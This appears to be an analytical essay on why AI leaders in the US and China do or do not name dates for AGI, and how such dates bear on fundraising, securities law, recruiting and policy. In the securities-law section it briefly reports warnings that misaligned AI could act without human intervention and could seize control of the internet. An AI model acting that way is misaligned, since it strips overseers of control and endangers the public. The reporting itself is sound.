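Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation* reports that Liang had given only two media interviews by January 2025, both to the Chinese outlet Waves. The second, available in English in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, describes a "seldom-seen" founder who spends his days reading papers, writing code and joining group discussions. A commentator quoted in OODA Loop's *DeepSeek’s Liang Wenfeng breaks his silence* says Chinese AI founders in general "tend to stay away from the media" and put their energy into building models.

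A lack of opportunity to speak explains very well why there are fewer Chinese statements of every kind. If it also explained why Chinese leaders name a year for AGI less often, they would do so about as often as Americans once they had time to talk. Wu had 25 minutes on stage in September 2025 for a speech about the path to AGI and superintelligence. Liang had four hours to talk. Neither gave a year for AGI, so a lack of opportunity can't be the whole reason.

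The kind of occasion may matter more than the number. Wu was giving a speech, so nobody could ask him for a date, whereas Altman was being interviewed when he forecast AGI within Trump's term. Liang took questions, but each investor asked only once, and the host moved on when Liang changed the subject. The moderator in Beijing, by contrast, went back to Lin and got a number. A persistent interviewer might well get a range from Liang, as Waves did in 2024.

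This explanation is harder to dismiss for Yang, because few of his statements about AGI are on record and a single long interview could change his place in the table.

### Little to gain

A date for AGI may also be of little use to a Chinese AI leader. Investors are the most likely to want one. Liang's funding round of about 50 billion yuan was fully subscribed, and he contributed 40% of it himself, or about 20 billion. A founder who is the largest investor in his own company has less need to persuade other investors by predicting a date.

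The Chinese companies' position as followers also matters. Yao Shunyu argued at the summit that once someone has shown that a technical path works, Chinese teams can copy it quickly and sometimes improve on it. A company with that strategy cares less about when AGI will arrive than about how far behind the leader it is, and Chinese leaders do estimate how long catching up will take. Liang said it would take one to two years to match foreign models, and Lin gave odds on China taking the lead within three to five years. ChinaTalk remarks that Liang doesn't sound as though he is racing against time, and that a follower has reason to hope the race is far from over. An early date for AGI would suggest that his company had little time to catch up.

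Robin Li's forecast also fits this explanation, since a late date can help a company that sells applications, though his estimate may have been sincere. Two years later he was still arguing for applications, telling Campbell (2026) in a TIME interview that chips or models alone matter less than what people do with them.

Forecasts still have uses in China. Lin recalled that in 2021 Alibaba's chip team asked him whether AI models would still use the Transformer, their standard design, in three years, because a new chip takes that long to produce. He answered that he didn't even know whether he would still be at Alibaba. Three years later the Transformer was still standard, he was still there, and the company had missed a chance to design chips and models together. He said he deeply regretted not pushing the chip team harder.

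Liang's answers at the closed meeting could mean that he had nothing to gain from naming a date, or only that he had no idea when continual learning would work. But Hassabis names the same missing ability and still gives a range, so a leader can name a date without knowing how to achieve continual learning. Hassabis wants governments and the public to take AI seriously, which gives him a reason to name a date even when the evidence for it is poor. Liang gave his investors no sign that he wanted to alarm anyone, and in four hours he never raised the dangers of AGI.

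## Dates in fundraising

Liang could raise money without naming a year partly because he needed little outside money. The American companies need far more. Anthropic raised $107.3 billion from its November 2026 public offering and an accompanying private placement, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). That is about 15 times the size of DeepSeek's first round. A company that seeks this much before it makes steady profits has to persuade investors that the wait will be worthwhile, and predicting that AGI will arrive soon makes the wait seem shorter.

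### What a near date is worth

Investors value future money less than money today, because they could earn a return elsewhere in the meantime. If they want a return of *r* a year, a payoff *F* that arrives in *t* years is worth *F*/(1 + *r*)^*t* now. Suppose a company will be worth $1 trillion on the day it builds AGI, and its investors want 20% a year, which is plausible for a risky business. The payoff is worth about $580 billion today if AGI is three years away, but about $65 billion, a ninth as much, if it is 15 years away.

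The wait also costs money. Suppose the company spends $50 billion a year more than it earns until AGI arrives. The table shows that spending discounted at the same 20% rate, with amounts rounded to the nearest $5 billion.

| Years until AGI | Value today of the payoff | Value today of the spending | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $580 billion | $105 billion | +$475 billion |
| 5 | $400 billion | $150 billion | +$250 billion |
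| 10 | $160 billion | $210 billion | −$50 billion |
| 15 | $65 billion | $235 billion | −$170 billion |

If AGI takes a little under nine years, the investment breaks even. Liang's 2024 estimates were two, five or ten years. Two or five years would justify the spending, but ten would not.

So far the example assumes that AGI is certain to arrive. If it might never arrive, and the company would spend the money anyway, the investment is worthwhile with a three-year date if the chance of success is above about 18%. With a five-year date, the chance must be above about 37%. With a date 10 or 15 years away, the investment isn't worthwhile even if success is certain. Investors with serious doubts can still justify investing if the date is near, which is probably the main use of a near date in fundraising. The effect is weaker for patient investors. If they require a return of 10%, the payoff in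 three years is worth three times the payoff in 15 years, rather than nine times.

A near date also makes waiting look riskier to investors. Someone who expects AGI in 15 years can wait five years and still invest, whereas someone who expects it in three may have only one or two funding rounds left to join. A near date favours the current leader too, since rivals have less time to overtake it. If AI then starts to improve itself, the leader might pull further ahead.

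Even an accurate forecast of when AGI will arrive doesn't guarantee that investors will profit from it. If several companies build AGI within months of one another, competition could force them to pass most of the benefit on to customers. OpenAI has already cut the prices of its cheaper models and told investors that it might cut them further, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*.

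### Anthropic's pitch and OpenAI's commitments

In 2023, when Anthropic was trying to raise as much as $5 billion over two years, it told investors that the companies that trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in later cycles. TechCrunch obtained the pitch and published the claim in April of that year.

The years in Anthropic's pitch were dates for AI models. Its argument depended on the lead becoming permanent by 2026, but it did not require AGI to arrive by then, so someone who thought AGI was 20 years away could have accepted it and invested. The pitch still gave investors a deadline, because a company that wanted to train one of the best models of 2025 had to raise the money for chips well before that year.

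Anthropic made a similar case to the public in its prospectus of October 2026, but tied it to an event instead of particular years. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's commentary on the prospectus, the core of the business plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and the company claims that it will lose to its rivals if it does not get there. The commentary also reports that Anthropic struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026, then regained the best model with Claude Opus 5.5, so a lead between the two companies seems to last only months. This does not refute the 2023 pitch, because both companies could still be out of reach of everyone else.

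OpenAI has had to justify even larger plans. In November 2025 Altman wrote on X that the company had computing commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. He defended them by forecasting revenue of hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 and arguing that data centres take so long to build that OpenAI had to start at once. He also thought having too little computing power was a bigger risk than having too much. His 2030 date is for revenue, which either AGI or a very popular assistant well short of AGI would help OpenAI to earn.

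OpenAI's sums are close to those in the worked example. SmartAsset's *OpenAI IPO Date* reports a projection that OpenAI will spend nearly $280 billion more than it takes in between 2026 and 2030, an average of $56 billion a year. At that rate, each year of delay matters a great deal. But when OpenAI sought new money in October 2026, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, its reported pitch was about current and near-term revenue. According to a Reuters source cited by The Paypers, the company told investors that annualised revenue had reached $50 billion since the launch of Astra and would reach $70 billion by the end of the year. The account does not mention AGI, though Altman had given TIME a date for it two months earlier.

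In a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei said that Anthropic could go bankrupt if it bought computing power for a boom that came a year later than expected. For this reason, he was buying less than his own forecasts might seem to justify. He gives powerful AI a 50% chance of arriving by early 2029, and Anthropic would still have to pay its suppliers if the technology came later.

### The Microsoft clause

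Under the original terms of OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, its largest backer, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not extend to AGI. If OpenAI's board had declared that the company had reached AGI, Microsoft could have lost access to OpenAI's most valuable product. The $100 billion profit test made an early declaration harder, but Microsoft still had reason to fear predictions that AGI would arrive soon, even though other investors would welcome them.

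OpenAI and Microsoft revised their agreement in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised itself as a public benefit corporation. OpenAI could no longer declare AGI alone, because an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. Microsoft secured rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any that came after AGI. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel confirmed AGI. Microsoft also held roughly 27% of the reorganised company, according to SmartAsset, so AGI would end the revenue payments but presumably make Microsoft's stake more valuable.

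In April 2026 the companies changed the terms again. The revenue payments would now run until 2030, regardless of OpenAI's technological progress. The fixed date replaced an end point tied to AGI, which had no agreed definition.

These changes remove one possible motive for Altman's forecast of August 2026. Under the original clause, a critic could have suspected him of preparing to get OpenAI out of its obligations to Microsoft. By then, however, OpenAI would not have saved any money under the agreement if Altman personally called an internal system AGI.

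### What securities law does to a forecast

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must file a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue over an important misstatement or omission in that document without proving that the company meant to deceive them. An AGI forecast in an S-1 therefore carries a legal risk that the same forecast on a podcast does not.

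Under American law, a company's statement about its future is a forward-looking statement. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 protects listed companies from many private lawsuits over such statements if the companies identify the statements as forecasts and attach meaningful warnings. This protection does not cover statements made in connection with an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public.

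In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement just because it turns out to be wrong, but that it can mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about its basis. If Anthropic had written in its S-1 that it expected powerful AI by 2029, and that year passed without it, shareholders' lawyers would want to see the internal forecasts and ask which researchers had disagreed. A sentence that says only what AI "could" do is much harder to challenge.

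The law also limits publicity before a sale, since regulators may treat an enthusiastic interview as an unauthorised offer of shares. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1. The notice, which followed a rule for such announcements, gave no price or number of shares and said the offering would depend on market conditions. When a columnist asked about the published prospectus in October, Anthropic declined to comment, citing the quiet-period rules, according to the L.A. Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026).

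Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in the same week as the June notice, includes a timeline of how the company's staff build AI. The dated stages run from people writing code on laptops, through chatbots and coding agents, to the autonomous agents of 2026. The last stage, in which agents build and train their successors, is labelled "20XX?". The timeline resembles Liang's staircase, with years for the lower steps and none for self-improvement. Lawyers may have preferred to omit the year, but it is just as likely that Anthropic did not know it.

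### How far the law changed what companies said

Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that misaligned systems could act "at scale without human intervention", as reported by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. These warnings give no dates. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports them alongside a much more specific warning Amodei had given in September, that AI might be able to direct a swarm of agents and seize control of the whole internet in six to 12 months. Counted from September 2026, that is between March and September 2027.

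The contrast fits the legal explanation, but much of it would arise anyway from the purpose of risk factors. A company lists dangers so that investors cannot later complain that it hid them, and guessing when a danger will arrive adds nothing to that protection. Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, told CBS News in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly disclose a great many risks. Anthropic also hedged its hopes, writing that it could not assure investors that it would achieve its purpose of developing AI for the benefit of humanity.

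Altman kept giving dates for AGI after OpenAI filed to go public, which suggests that the law does not strongly discourage them. OpenAI announced on 8 June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted its own draft S-1. It had not decided when to list, and according to SmartAsset, Altman has suggested that it will not list before 2027. In July he said we were in the singularity, and in August he forecast AGI by the end of the year. The rules are looser when a listing is far off and the speaker does not mention a sale of shares. His remarks at re:Invent in December were vaguer, as one would expect if a listing was getting closer, but he had also spoken vaguely before OpenAI filed.

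Now that Anthropic is listed, the 1995 law can protect its ordinary forecasts. If legal risk kept AGI dates out of its prospectus, they may start to appear in its reports to shareholders, with warnings attached. OpenAI will probably become more careful about giving dates as its own offering approaches. If either company does the opposite, its chief executive's personality probably matters more than the law.

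### What moved Anthropic's price

Anthropic's IPO also tests whether investors were valuing the company on Amodei's forecast date for AGI. In early October 2026, prospective buyers thought the company might be worth up to $2 trillion. They lowered the figure to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion after Anthropic briefed them on its finances later that month. After the Nasdaq 100 index fell 6.4% on 5 November, the range under discussion dropped to between $1.2 trillion and $1.3 trillion, according to The Paypers. Financial results and market mood were enough to cut the valuation by about a third in five weeks, without any change in Amodei's forecast.

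*Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026) reports that when trading began on 19 November, the shares opened at $111.50, against an offer price of $83, and closed at $97.17. It quotes an analyst who thought some buyers did not want to miss a rare chance to own part of a leading AI company. That is close to the argument that waiting is costly, but the shortage would have been of shares at the offer price.

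Anthropic told investors that the world's knowledge work in 2025 had an economic value of about $40 trillion, which Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* treats as the company's estimate of its potential market. How much investors should pay today for a share of that market depends on when AI can do the work, as the discounting example shows. Investors had to assume a year themselves, and many probably knew the years Amodei had given in interviews. The absence of a date from the risk factors is therefore weak evidence that dates did not affect the price.

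Anthropic's spending plans depend on timing. The company had committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, according to The Tech Portal. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion. At that rate, the commitments would take about 13 years of revenue to pay off, even if Anthropic had no other expenses. It can cover the $69.8 billion due in the next 12 months, since it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments. After that it needs rapid growth. Powerful AI by 2029 would presumably provide that growth, but several more years of selling better coding tools might too.

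### DeepSeek's two rounds

DeepSeek's fundraising is the best available test of whether a company needs to give a date for AGI to raise money. Liang told investors that AGI was the goal and that he had no method for the next step, and he gave no year. According to Wallstreetcn's *DeepSeek重启融资，投前估值5000亿元*, which carries a report from the business magazine Caijing, investors had offered more than 100 billion yuan for a round of 50 billion.

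The 100 billion yuan figure comes from a participant in the deal who had reason to make it sound popular. Even so, demand was high. Liang supplied about 20 billion yuan, which left 30 billion for everyone else. If the 100 billion included his money, outsiders wanted to invest at least 80 billion, more than two and a half times what he would accept from them.

Reports of the company's valuation differ. The Standard gives roughly $52 billion, while Jiang and Chen give about 400 billion yuan ($59.2 billion) after the investment. Both can be right, because the lower figure matches a valuation of about 350 billion yuan before the investment. At the higher valuation, the outside investors' 30 billion yuan bought about 7.5% of the company.

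In July, DeepSeek was negotiating a second round of at least 10 billion yuan, at a valuation of at least 480 billion yuan, when the transcript of the May meeting spread online. DeepSeek told some investors that they would not sign in the coming days as expected. Liang suspended the deal partly because he was frustrated by the reports, according to *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026). The article does not suggest that investors lost interest after reading about his uncertainty.

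The round resumed in August on a larger scale, with DeepSeek seeking 50 billion yuan at a valuation of about 500 billion yuan before the investment (pre-money). It planned to sign agreements late that month. The Standard's *DeepSeek resumes second funding round at pre-money valuation of 500b yuan* reports that the company and its investors wanted to keep a low profile this time. Wallstreetcn calculates that the pre-money valuation was 43% higher than in the first round. The June investors had gained 25%, because their money had already raised the company's value to 400 billion yuan.

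In May, only the people at the meeting heard Liang decline to say when AGI would arrive. By August, his remarks had leaked and anyone in China could read them, including his admission that Chinese models lagged behind foreign ones. Investors were still competing for places, and both the price and the amount on offer had gone up, which suggests that the lack of a date didn't worry them. But the market for Chinese AI companies was also rising, so the leak may have done some harm that this enthusiasm hid.

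Liang's case is unusual because few founders are wealthy enough to contribute as large a share. Bloomberg put his fortune at $16.7 billion before the first round, so his contribution of about $3 billion was roughly 18% of his wealth. The new valuation raised his fortune to $36 billion, the largest of anyone who has founded an AI model company. Amodei would have needed about $43 billion to supply 40% of the money Anthropic raised in November. He and his six co-founders together held shares worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, or about $21 billion each if their stakes were equal, and they could not have used those shares to buy more.

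Liang's $3 billion investment also gave outside investors less reason to ask for a timetable. Investors often ask for one because they worry that a founder is spending other people's money on something unrealistic, and a founder who invests that much of his own eases much of that worry. Some of the outside investors also had their own reasons to invest. Tencent can use DeepSeek's models in its large internet services, and the state's national AI fund presumably cares about Chinese technology as well as returns.

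DeepSeek, a famous company with a rich founder, raised $7 billion without giving a date for AGI. That doesn't mean an unknown company could do the same, or that DeepSeek could raise $100 billion that way.

### What Chinese investors were paying for

Caijing's account suggests that Chinese investors care about AGI but think more about who will reach it than when. It describes them as wanting a ticket for whichever ship will get there first. One dealmaker said that an AI model company was essentially priced as an option, not from a model of its cash flows.

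An option gives its holder a share of the gains if something goes well, and the most the holder can lose is the price. In the discounting example, every extra year of waiting makes the payoff worth less. An option holder may welcome more time because it allows more chances for a very good outcome, and uncertainty about the year doesn't make the option worse. Shares in an AI company are only partly like an option, since the company keeps spending and will ask for more money to preserve its chance of success. But investors who think this way can buy shares from Liang without him naming a year, provided they believe he has a good chance of being first.

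Moonshot's fundraising supports this. When the company opened a round in June 2026, middlemen with allocations tried for days to sell them and found no buyers, and some existing shareholders offered to sell at a valuation of $18 billion. Moonshot then released Kimi K3, which attracted attention around the world, and demand for the shares rose so much that some sellers raised their prices on the spot. The round closed at the end of July at about $31.5 billion, and the next one began immediately at $50 billion.

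Caijing attributes the change to the model and reports no new forecast from Yang. A good model is also evidence about AGI, because it shows that the team can make progress. Investors can test it for themselves in an afternoon, which they cannot do with a predicted year for AGI's arrival.

Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, had called superintelligence too vague to tie to a timeline, yet by June 2026 the stock market valued the company at $95 billion, according to Jiang and Chen. That was more than DeepSeek's valuation, although DeepSeek's founder talked about AGI at least as much. MiniMax, also listed in Hong Kong, was worth $17.7 billion. The companies are few and their businesses differ widely, so the ranking is weak evidence of what would have happened if any of them had promised AGI by 2030.

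### Alibaba's shares on the day of Wu's speech

Alibaba is already listed, so its share price reacts within minutes to what Wu says. On 22 September 2026, when he described larger models as a move towards superintelligence, its Hong Kong shares rose 5.1% to a one-month high, according to Khaleej Times.

Investors had plenty of other news that day. Alibaba unveiled the Zhenwu V900, a chip that Wu said had three times the performance of its predecessor, with mass production due in the first quarter of 2027. He expected chip shipments to grow significantly, which matters because Alibaba cannot freely buy the best American chips. He also set the 20-gigawatt target and described customer demand for AI as "exceptionally robust".

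The talk of superintelligence was the least new part of all this. Wu had made it the theme of his speech a year earlier, so investors who believed him had already had 12 months to buy the shares. The chip, the model sizes and the capacity target were new, and the chip and the capacity target bear directly on how much cloud computing Alibaba can sell. To separate their effects on the share price, an analyst would have to subtract the movement of the Hong Kong market, then match the remaining changes minute by minute to the order of the announcements. Even then, it would be hard to separate the effect of the superintelligence talk from that of the models, because Wu presented the models as the way to superintelligence.

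## Dates in recruiting

AI companies also compete for researchers, who invest years of work rather than money. A near date for AGI can influence researchers even more strongly than investors, because most researchers can work for only one company at a time.

### What a date offers a recruit

If AGI is three years away, a student who first spends two years finishing a doctorate will have one year left to work on it, compared with eight if AGI is ten years away. A recruit who believes in a near date will therefore think the decisive work is happening now. Someone who wants to help build the first AGI also has little reason to join a company that expects to get there three years after its rival, even for higher pay.

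Shares strengthen the case for joining early. If a company worth $100 billion gives a recruit $1 million in shares, those shares will be worth $10 million once the company is worth $1 trillion, provided it issues no new shares. A recruit who waits until the company is worth $500 billion will see her shares only double. These gains are the same whenever the company reaches $1 trillion, but a near date leaves recruits less time to join at the lower valuation.

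A near date can also deter people who think AGI is dangerous, because it would leave little time to reduce the danger. If the date passes without AGI, employees may trust the company less. Someone who gave up a better-paid job because the company forecast AGI in 2026 has reason to doubt its next forecast.

OpenAI's goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 has its own drawback for recruiting. A researcher who received a four-year share grant when Altman announced the goal in October 2025 would learn that the company hoped to automate her profession 19 months before the grant ended. Altman called the deadlines internal goals, so OpenAI's staff presumably work towards them. Whether the deadlines have attracted or deterred any recruits can only be inferred.

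### Zuckerberg's memo and offers

The best-documented link between a date and hiring comes from Meta in the summer of 2025. On 30 June, Mark Zuckerberg announced a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs, in a staff memo that Fortune (2025) printed in full. He wrote that superintelligence was "coming into sight" but gave no year. The closest he came to a deadline was a plan to reach the frontier "in the next year or so", which meant catching up with rivals' models. He introduced 11 new researchers by listing what each had built, and seven of them had worked on OpenAI's models.

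Two weeks later, Zuckerberg did give a timeframe. In *Inside Zuckerberg's AI Playbook*, Lessin (2025) asked him why he was hiring so many people, and why now. Zuckerberg answered that models were showing early glimpses of self-improvement. He said nobody knew whether superintelligence would take three, five or seven years, but Meta should "bet and act as if it's going to be ready" in two to three years, which implies July 2027 to July 2028. He said anyone who believed that would invest hundreds of billions of dollars and do whatever it took to build the strongest team.

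Zuckerberg gave a near date as part of his reason for spending heavily on recruits, but that doesn't show he used the date to persuade them. He said the people he recruited wanted "the fewest number of people reporting to me and the most GPUs", and liked the chance to build a lab from scratch. Shein (2025), in *Meta’s Plan is to 'Deliver Personal Superintelligence to Everyone'*, highlights his complaint that the press had under-reported computing power as a reason to join. Zuckerberg had an interest in saying so, because the press was reporting that people joined for the money.

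According to The Decoder (2025), Meta offered packages of up to $300 million over four years, with more than $100 million in the first year, and at least ten of the offers went to OpenAI employees. SemiAnalysis put the typical offer at $200 million over four years. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called reports of such figures false, according to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, but OpenAI began to improve its own pay in response to staff departures.

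If the typical offer really was $200 million, the 50 to 70 top researchers Zuckerberg had in mind would cost $2.5 billion to $3.5 billion a year, between 3% and 6% of what Meta planned to spend on data centres in 2025. A company that plans to spend so much on chips can justify very high pay for the people who will use them, whether it expects superintelligence in three years or ten.

Recruits also needed little confidence in a predicted date to find the offers attractive. Shares that vest over four years appeal most to people who expect the company to become far more valuable in that time. The shares due in the first year reportedly vested immediately, so recruits could sell them that year and benefit even if superintelligence never arrived.

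SemiAnalysis reports that research and engineering leaders at OpenAI did not accept some billion-dollar offers, and OODA Loop's *Here's What Mark Zuckerberg Is Offering Top AI Talent* mentions a senior researcher who turned down the post of chief scientist. Other OpenAI staff wondered whether they would have as much influence at Meta. People who thought the next few years would be decisive might well care more about influence than money, but the reports don't give that as their reason.

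Employers can also create urgency without saying when AGI will arrive. In Meta's public letter *Personal Superintelligence*, Zuckerberg called the rest of the decade "the decisive period" for settling what the technology would be used for. Anthropic created urgency from the newness of a project, telling applicants for a team that builds AI tools for work outside programming, "The engineers who join now will define where it goes."

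### A near date for xAI's staff

Elon Musk went further and named a year. At a staff meeting in December 2025, he suggested that his AI company, xAI, might reach AGI as soon as 2026, and said it could become the market leader if it survived the next two to three years. Shibu (2025) reports this in *Elon Musk Has an Optimistic Message for xAI Staff*, citing Business Insider, whose source called the mood "peppy". Of the American cases here, this is the most direct example of a leader using a near date for AGI with staff.

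Several senior people left soon afterwards. *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) reported that two co-founders and at least six other researchers had left in the few weeks up to 11 February 2026. By mid-March, nine of Musk's 11 co-founders at the company had left, four of them since the start of February, according to Fortune (2026).

One of the four, Jimmy Ba, left just as he thought the most important stage was about to begin. In his farewell post he predicted that AI systems that improve themselves would "likely go live" within 12 months, according to The Decoder's *Half of xAI's co-founders have now left Elon Musk's AI startup* (2026). Musk's date was not enough to keep the four, but their departures don't prove that it drove them away, since he was also rebuilding xAI "from the foundations up" and combining it with his rocket company, SpaceX.

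Google had a similar experience. When Hassabis changed jobs in August 2026, he told staff that AGI was close. On the same day Jeff Dean, who had worked at Google for 27 years, announced he was leaving to start a company with three other well-known researchers. Noam Shazeer, who helped lead work on Gemini, Google's main AI model, had already gone to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis, had gone to Anthropic.

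Nolan doesn't report Shazeer's and Jumper's reasons, but Google's next flagship model was months late at the time, so they may have feared that a slower employer would miss AGI. Dean gave a different reason. He told *The New York Times* that outside a public company his team would be freer to make decisions that were not purely financial.

### Researchers on why they joined or left

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, came closest to saying that timing led him to join a company. When he joined Anthropic in May 2026, he wrote that the next few years of work on large language models would be "especially formative" (quoted in Axios, *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic*, 2026). His job was to help start a team that uses Claude to speed up research on training new models, which would put him close to recursive self-improvement if it happened. But his remark doesn't necessarily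 mean he expected AGI in those years, and he also said he wanted to get back to research.

Jacob Coxon cited a near date in explaining why he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He wrote that AI's developers sincerely thought it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He had previously worked at OpenAI, and The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that he was leaving the industry altogether.

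Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and needed six for his shares to start vesting, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Giving up those shares is better evidence than the post itself that he meant what he wrote, although he still held shares in OpenAI.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon but stayed at the company. He put the chance that AI would kill everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, according to Fortune (2026), and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. The lack of a plan may be a reason to stay for someone whose job is to find one. Coxon thought that his former colleagues understood the stakes but were "locked in a race", as CTech quotes him. The two men disagree more about whether working at Anthropic is the right response than about how soon the danger might come.

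Anthropic also recruits people who want to reduce the danger. Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) described Anthropic's hiring in July as an effort to prevent catastrophe. A near date for AGI could attract such people by making the work seem more urgent, but it could also drive away people who think the company should slow down.

Earlier departures from OpenAI reveal less about dates, since people can object to a race without knowing when it will end. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, estimated in August 2024 that nearly half the staff who had focused on long-term risks had left within several months, according to Fortune (2024). *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Steven Adler, a safety researcher, called the race towards AGI a "very risky gamble" when he announced his departure.

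Jerry Tworek, formerly one of OpenAI's top researchers, believes AGI could arrive by 2029. He left because he felt the company no longer had room for risky fundamental research. The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled* reports that he thinks AGI will require continual learning. Liang also thinks this, and claims to give his staff the freedom that Tworek found lacking at OpenAI.

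### How Liang keeps his team

According to the leaked transcript, Liang told investors in May 2026 that the vision of AGI held his team together. He said the team's stability was the one interest DeepSeek would not compromise on. *DeepSeek Financing Story* (Liu, 2026) gives a similar account, in which Liang called stability the company's biggest risk and more important than money or resources.

Liang also told investors that share options made people less likely to leave. The funding round helped by putting a price on DeepSeek's shares. At a valuation of 400 billion yuan, a 0.01% stake is worth 40 million yuan, or nearly $6 million, before the cost of exercising the options. Employees could see that gain without anyone predicting when AGI would arrive.

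Liu reports that Liang's most important demand of investors was that they not poach DeepSeek's employees or encourage them to start their own companies. One investor, Tencent, also employs AI researchers, so the demand would restrain at least one wealthy rival if Tencent honours it. The demand also suggests that Liang did not expect a shared goal to stop every employee from accepting an outside offer.

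According to ChinaTalk, Liang tries to limit required work to half of his employees' time and lets them spend the other half on whatever research interests them, if computing power is available. They rarely work overtime. He argued that good ideas come from idle curiosity, which researchers under constant pressure have no room for.

This policy suits Liang's view that AGI depends on a discovery nobody has made. A manager can't break the search for an unknown method into tasks with deadlines, but can give many people time to look for it. A date for AGI might even do harm if staff treated it as a deadline. Anthropic, by contrast, tells applicants that it works as a single team on a few large research efforts. Liang's staff may have less freedom than the policy suggests, since he told the same investors that half of his core researchers were labelling data.

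Liang was relaxed about delays, which he expected to set a stable team back by half a year, or a year at worst. Musk, by contrast, had told his employees that the next two to three years would determine whether xAI won. An employee who believes Liang has less reason to hurry, but also less reason to leave for a faster company.

Liang also avoids singling out individual researchers. He describes the staff as ordinary people who succeed through teamwork, whereas Zuckerberg's memo listed new recruits with their achievements. Liang's modesty may be sincere, but it also makes it harder for rivals to work out whom to hire.

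### Whether a goal without a date is enough

It is hard to tell how well Liang's methods work, because almost all the evidence comes from him. He was speaking to investors, who wanted to hear that the team would stay. Figures on how many researchers have left DeepSeek, or interviews with them, would be much better evidence.

The evidence from Moonshot and Alibaba is even thinner. Yang's talk in January 2026 was about engineering, and we learn little from it about why people work for him or stay. Lin Junyang was Qwen's technical lead when he spoke at the same summit, but he left that post later in the year. Wu had by then made superintelligence Alibaba's goal without setting a date, and that was not enough to keep Lin in the job. Lin may have cared more about the shortage of computing power for research, which he described at the summit, than about the lack of a date, but this is a guess.

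Employers may keep researchers about as well with a shared goal that has no date as with a near date for AGI. Ba and Tworek both expected major advances within a few years and left anyway. Tworek wanted freedom to do research, which an employer can offer without predicting when AGI will arrive. A near date probably helps more with hiring researchers than with keeping them, because a goal that might take 20 years gives them no reason to move this year. Karpathy's remark about the next few years fits that idea, but it is only one remark, and he did not mention AGI.

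## Dates in arguments over government policy

Investors and recruits can act on a predicted date within weeks, but governments often need years. American AI leaders argue that if AGI is coming soon, officials have to start before anyone can be sure the forecast is right, because laws take so long to pass. The Chinese government publishes its own target years for AI, and the best-known ones are for industry and adoption, not AGI.

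### The argument from lead time

The American argument has four premises:

1. Powerful AI will arrive around year X.
2. A policy takes Y years to go from proposal to effect.
3. The policy does much less good if it takes effect after X.
4. The present year is close to X − Y, or already past it.

Some leaders who expect AGI soon argue that the government should act now. Amodei made this argument most clearly in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026. He thought powerful AI was likely if scaling laws held for "only a year or two longer", while Congress could take several years to act.

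Taken literally, these figures suggest that a new law would come too late. A year or two from June 2026 is mid-2027 to mid-2028, but a law that takes three years would arrive in mid-2029. Amodei's answer is that laws can be passed faster. He thought a public backlash and the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had made politicians unusually willing to act quickly.

The argument can also be made without a certain date. In February 2026, Amodei put the odds of AGI at 50% by early 2029 and 90% by early 2036. On those odds, a three-year policy begun that month would have had an even chance of being ready in time. If the 40 percentage points between the two dates are spread evenly over the seven years, each year of delay after early 2029 adds about six points to the chance of being late. Spreading the first 50 points evenly over three years gives about 17 points a year,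 so on his figures a year saved before 2029 lowers that chance more than a year saved later.

Delay makes some policies less useful than others. Amodei wrote that a new drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through American or European regulation. A drug designed by AI in 2028 would reach patients in 2035 or 2036 unless regulators changed their procedures first. Better statistics on AI and jobs, by contrast, would be useful whenever they came.

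The four premises leave out a drawback of acting early. Amodei conceded that a law written in 2023 or 2024 would probably have imposed pointless requirements and missed the main dangers, because nobody yet knew what form those dangers would take. In 2025 Anthropic therefore supported laws that made AI companies disclose their safety procedures. By June 2026 he wanted independent testers to check the largest models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and the government to have the power to block their release. He changed his position because of new evidence of danger, even though his earliest date for powerful AI had slipped by about a year.

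### Chips before 2027

Amodei used a date to argue for export controls in January 2025, soon after DeepSeek released a model that came close to American ones at lower cost. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei (2025) denied that DeepSeek's success had weakened the case for keeping advanced chips from China. He wrote that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would need millions of chips and was "most likely to happen in 2026-2027" (quoted in 404 Media). Here he gave the date he expected, a firmer claim than "as early as 2026" in his essay of the previous October or the hunch he offered a year later.

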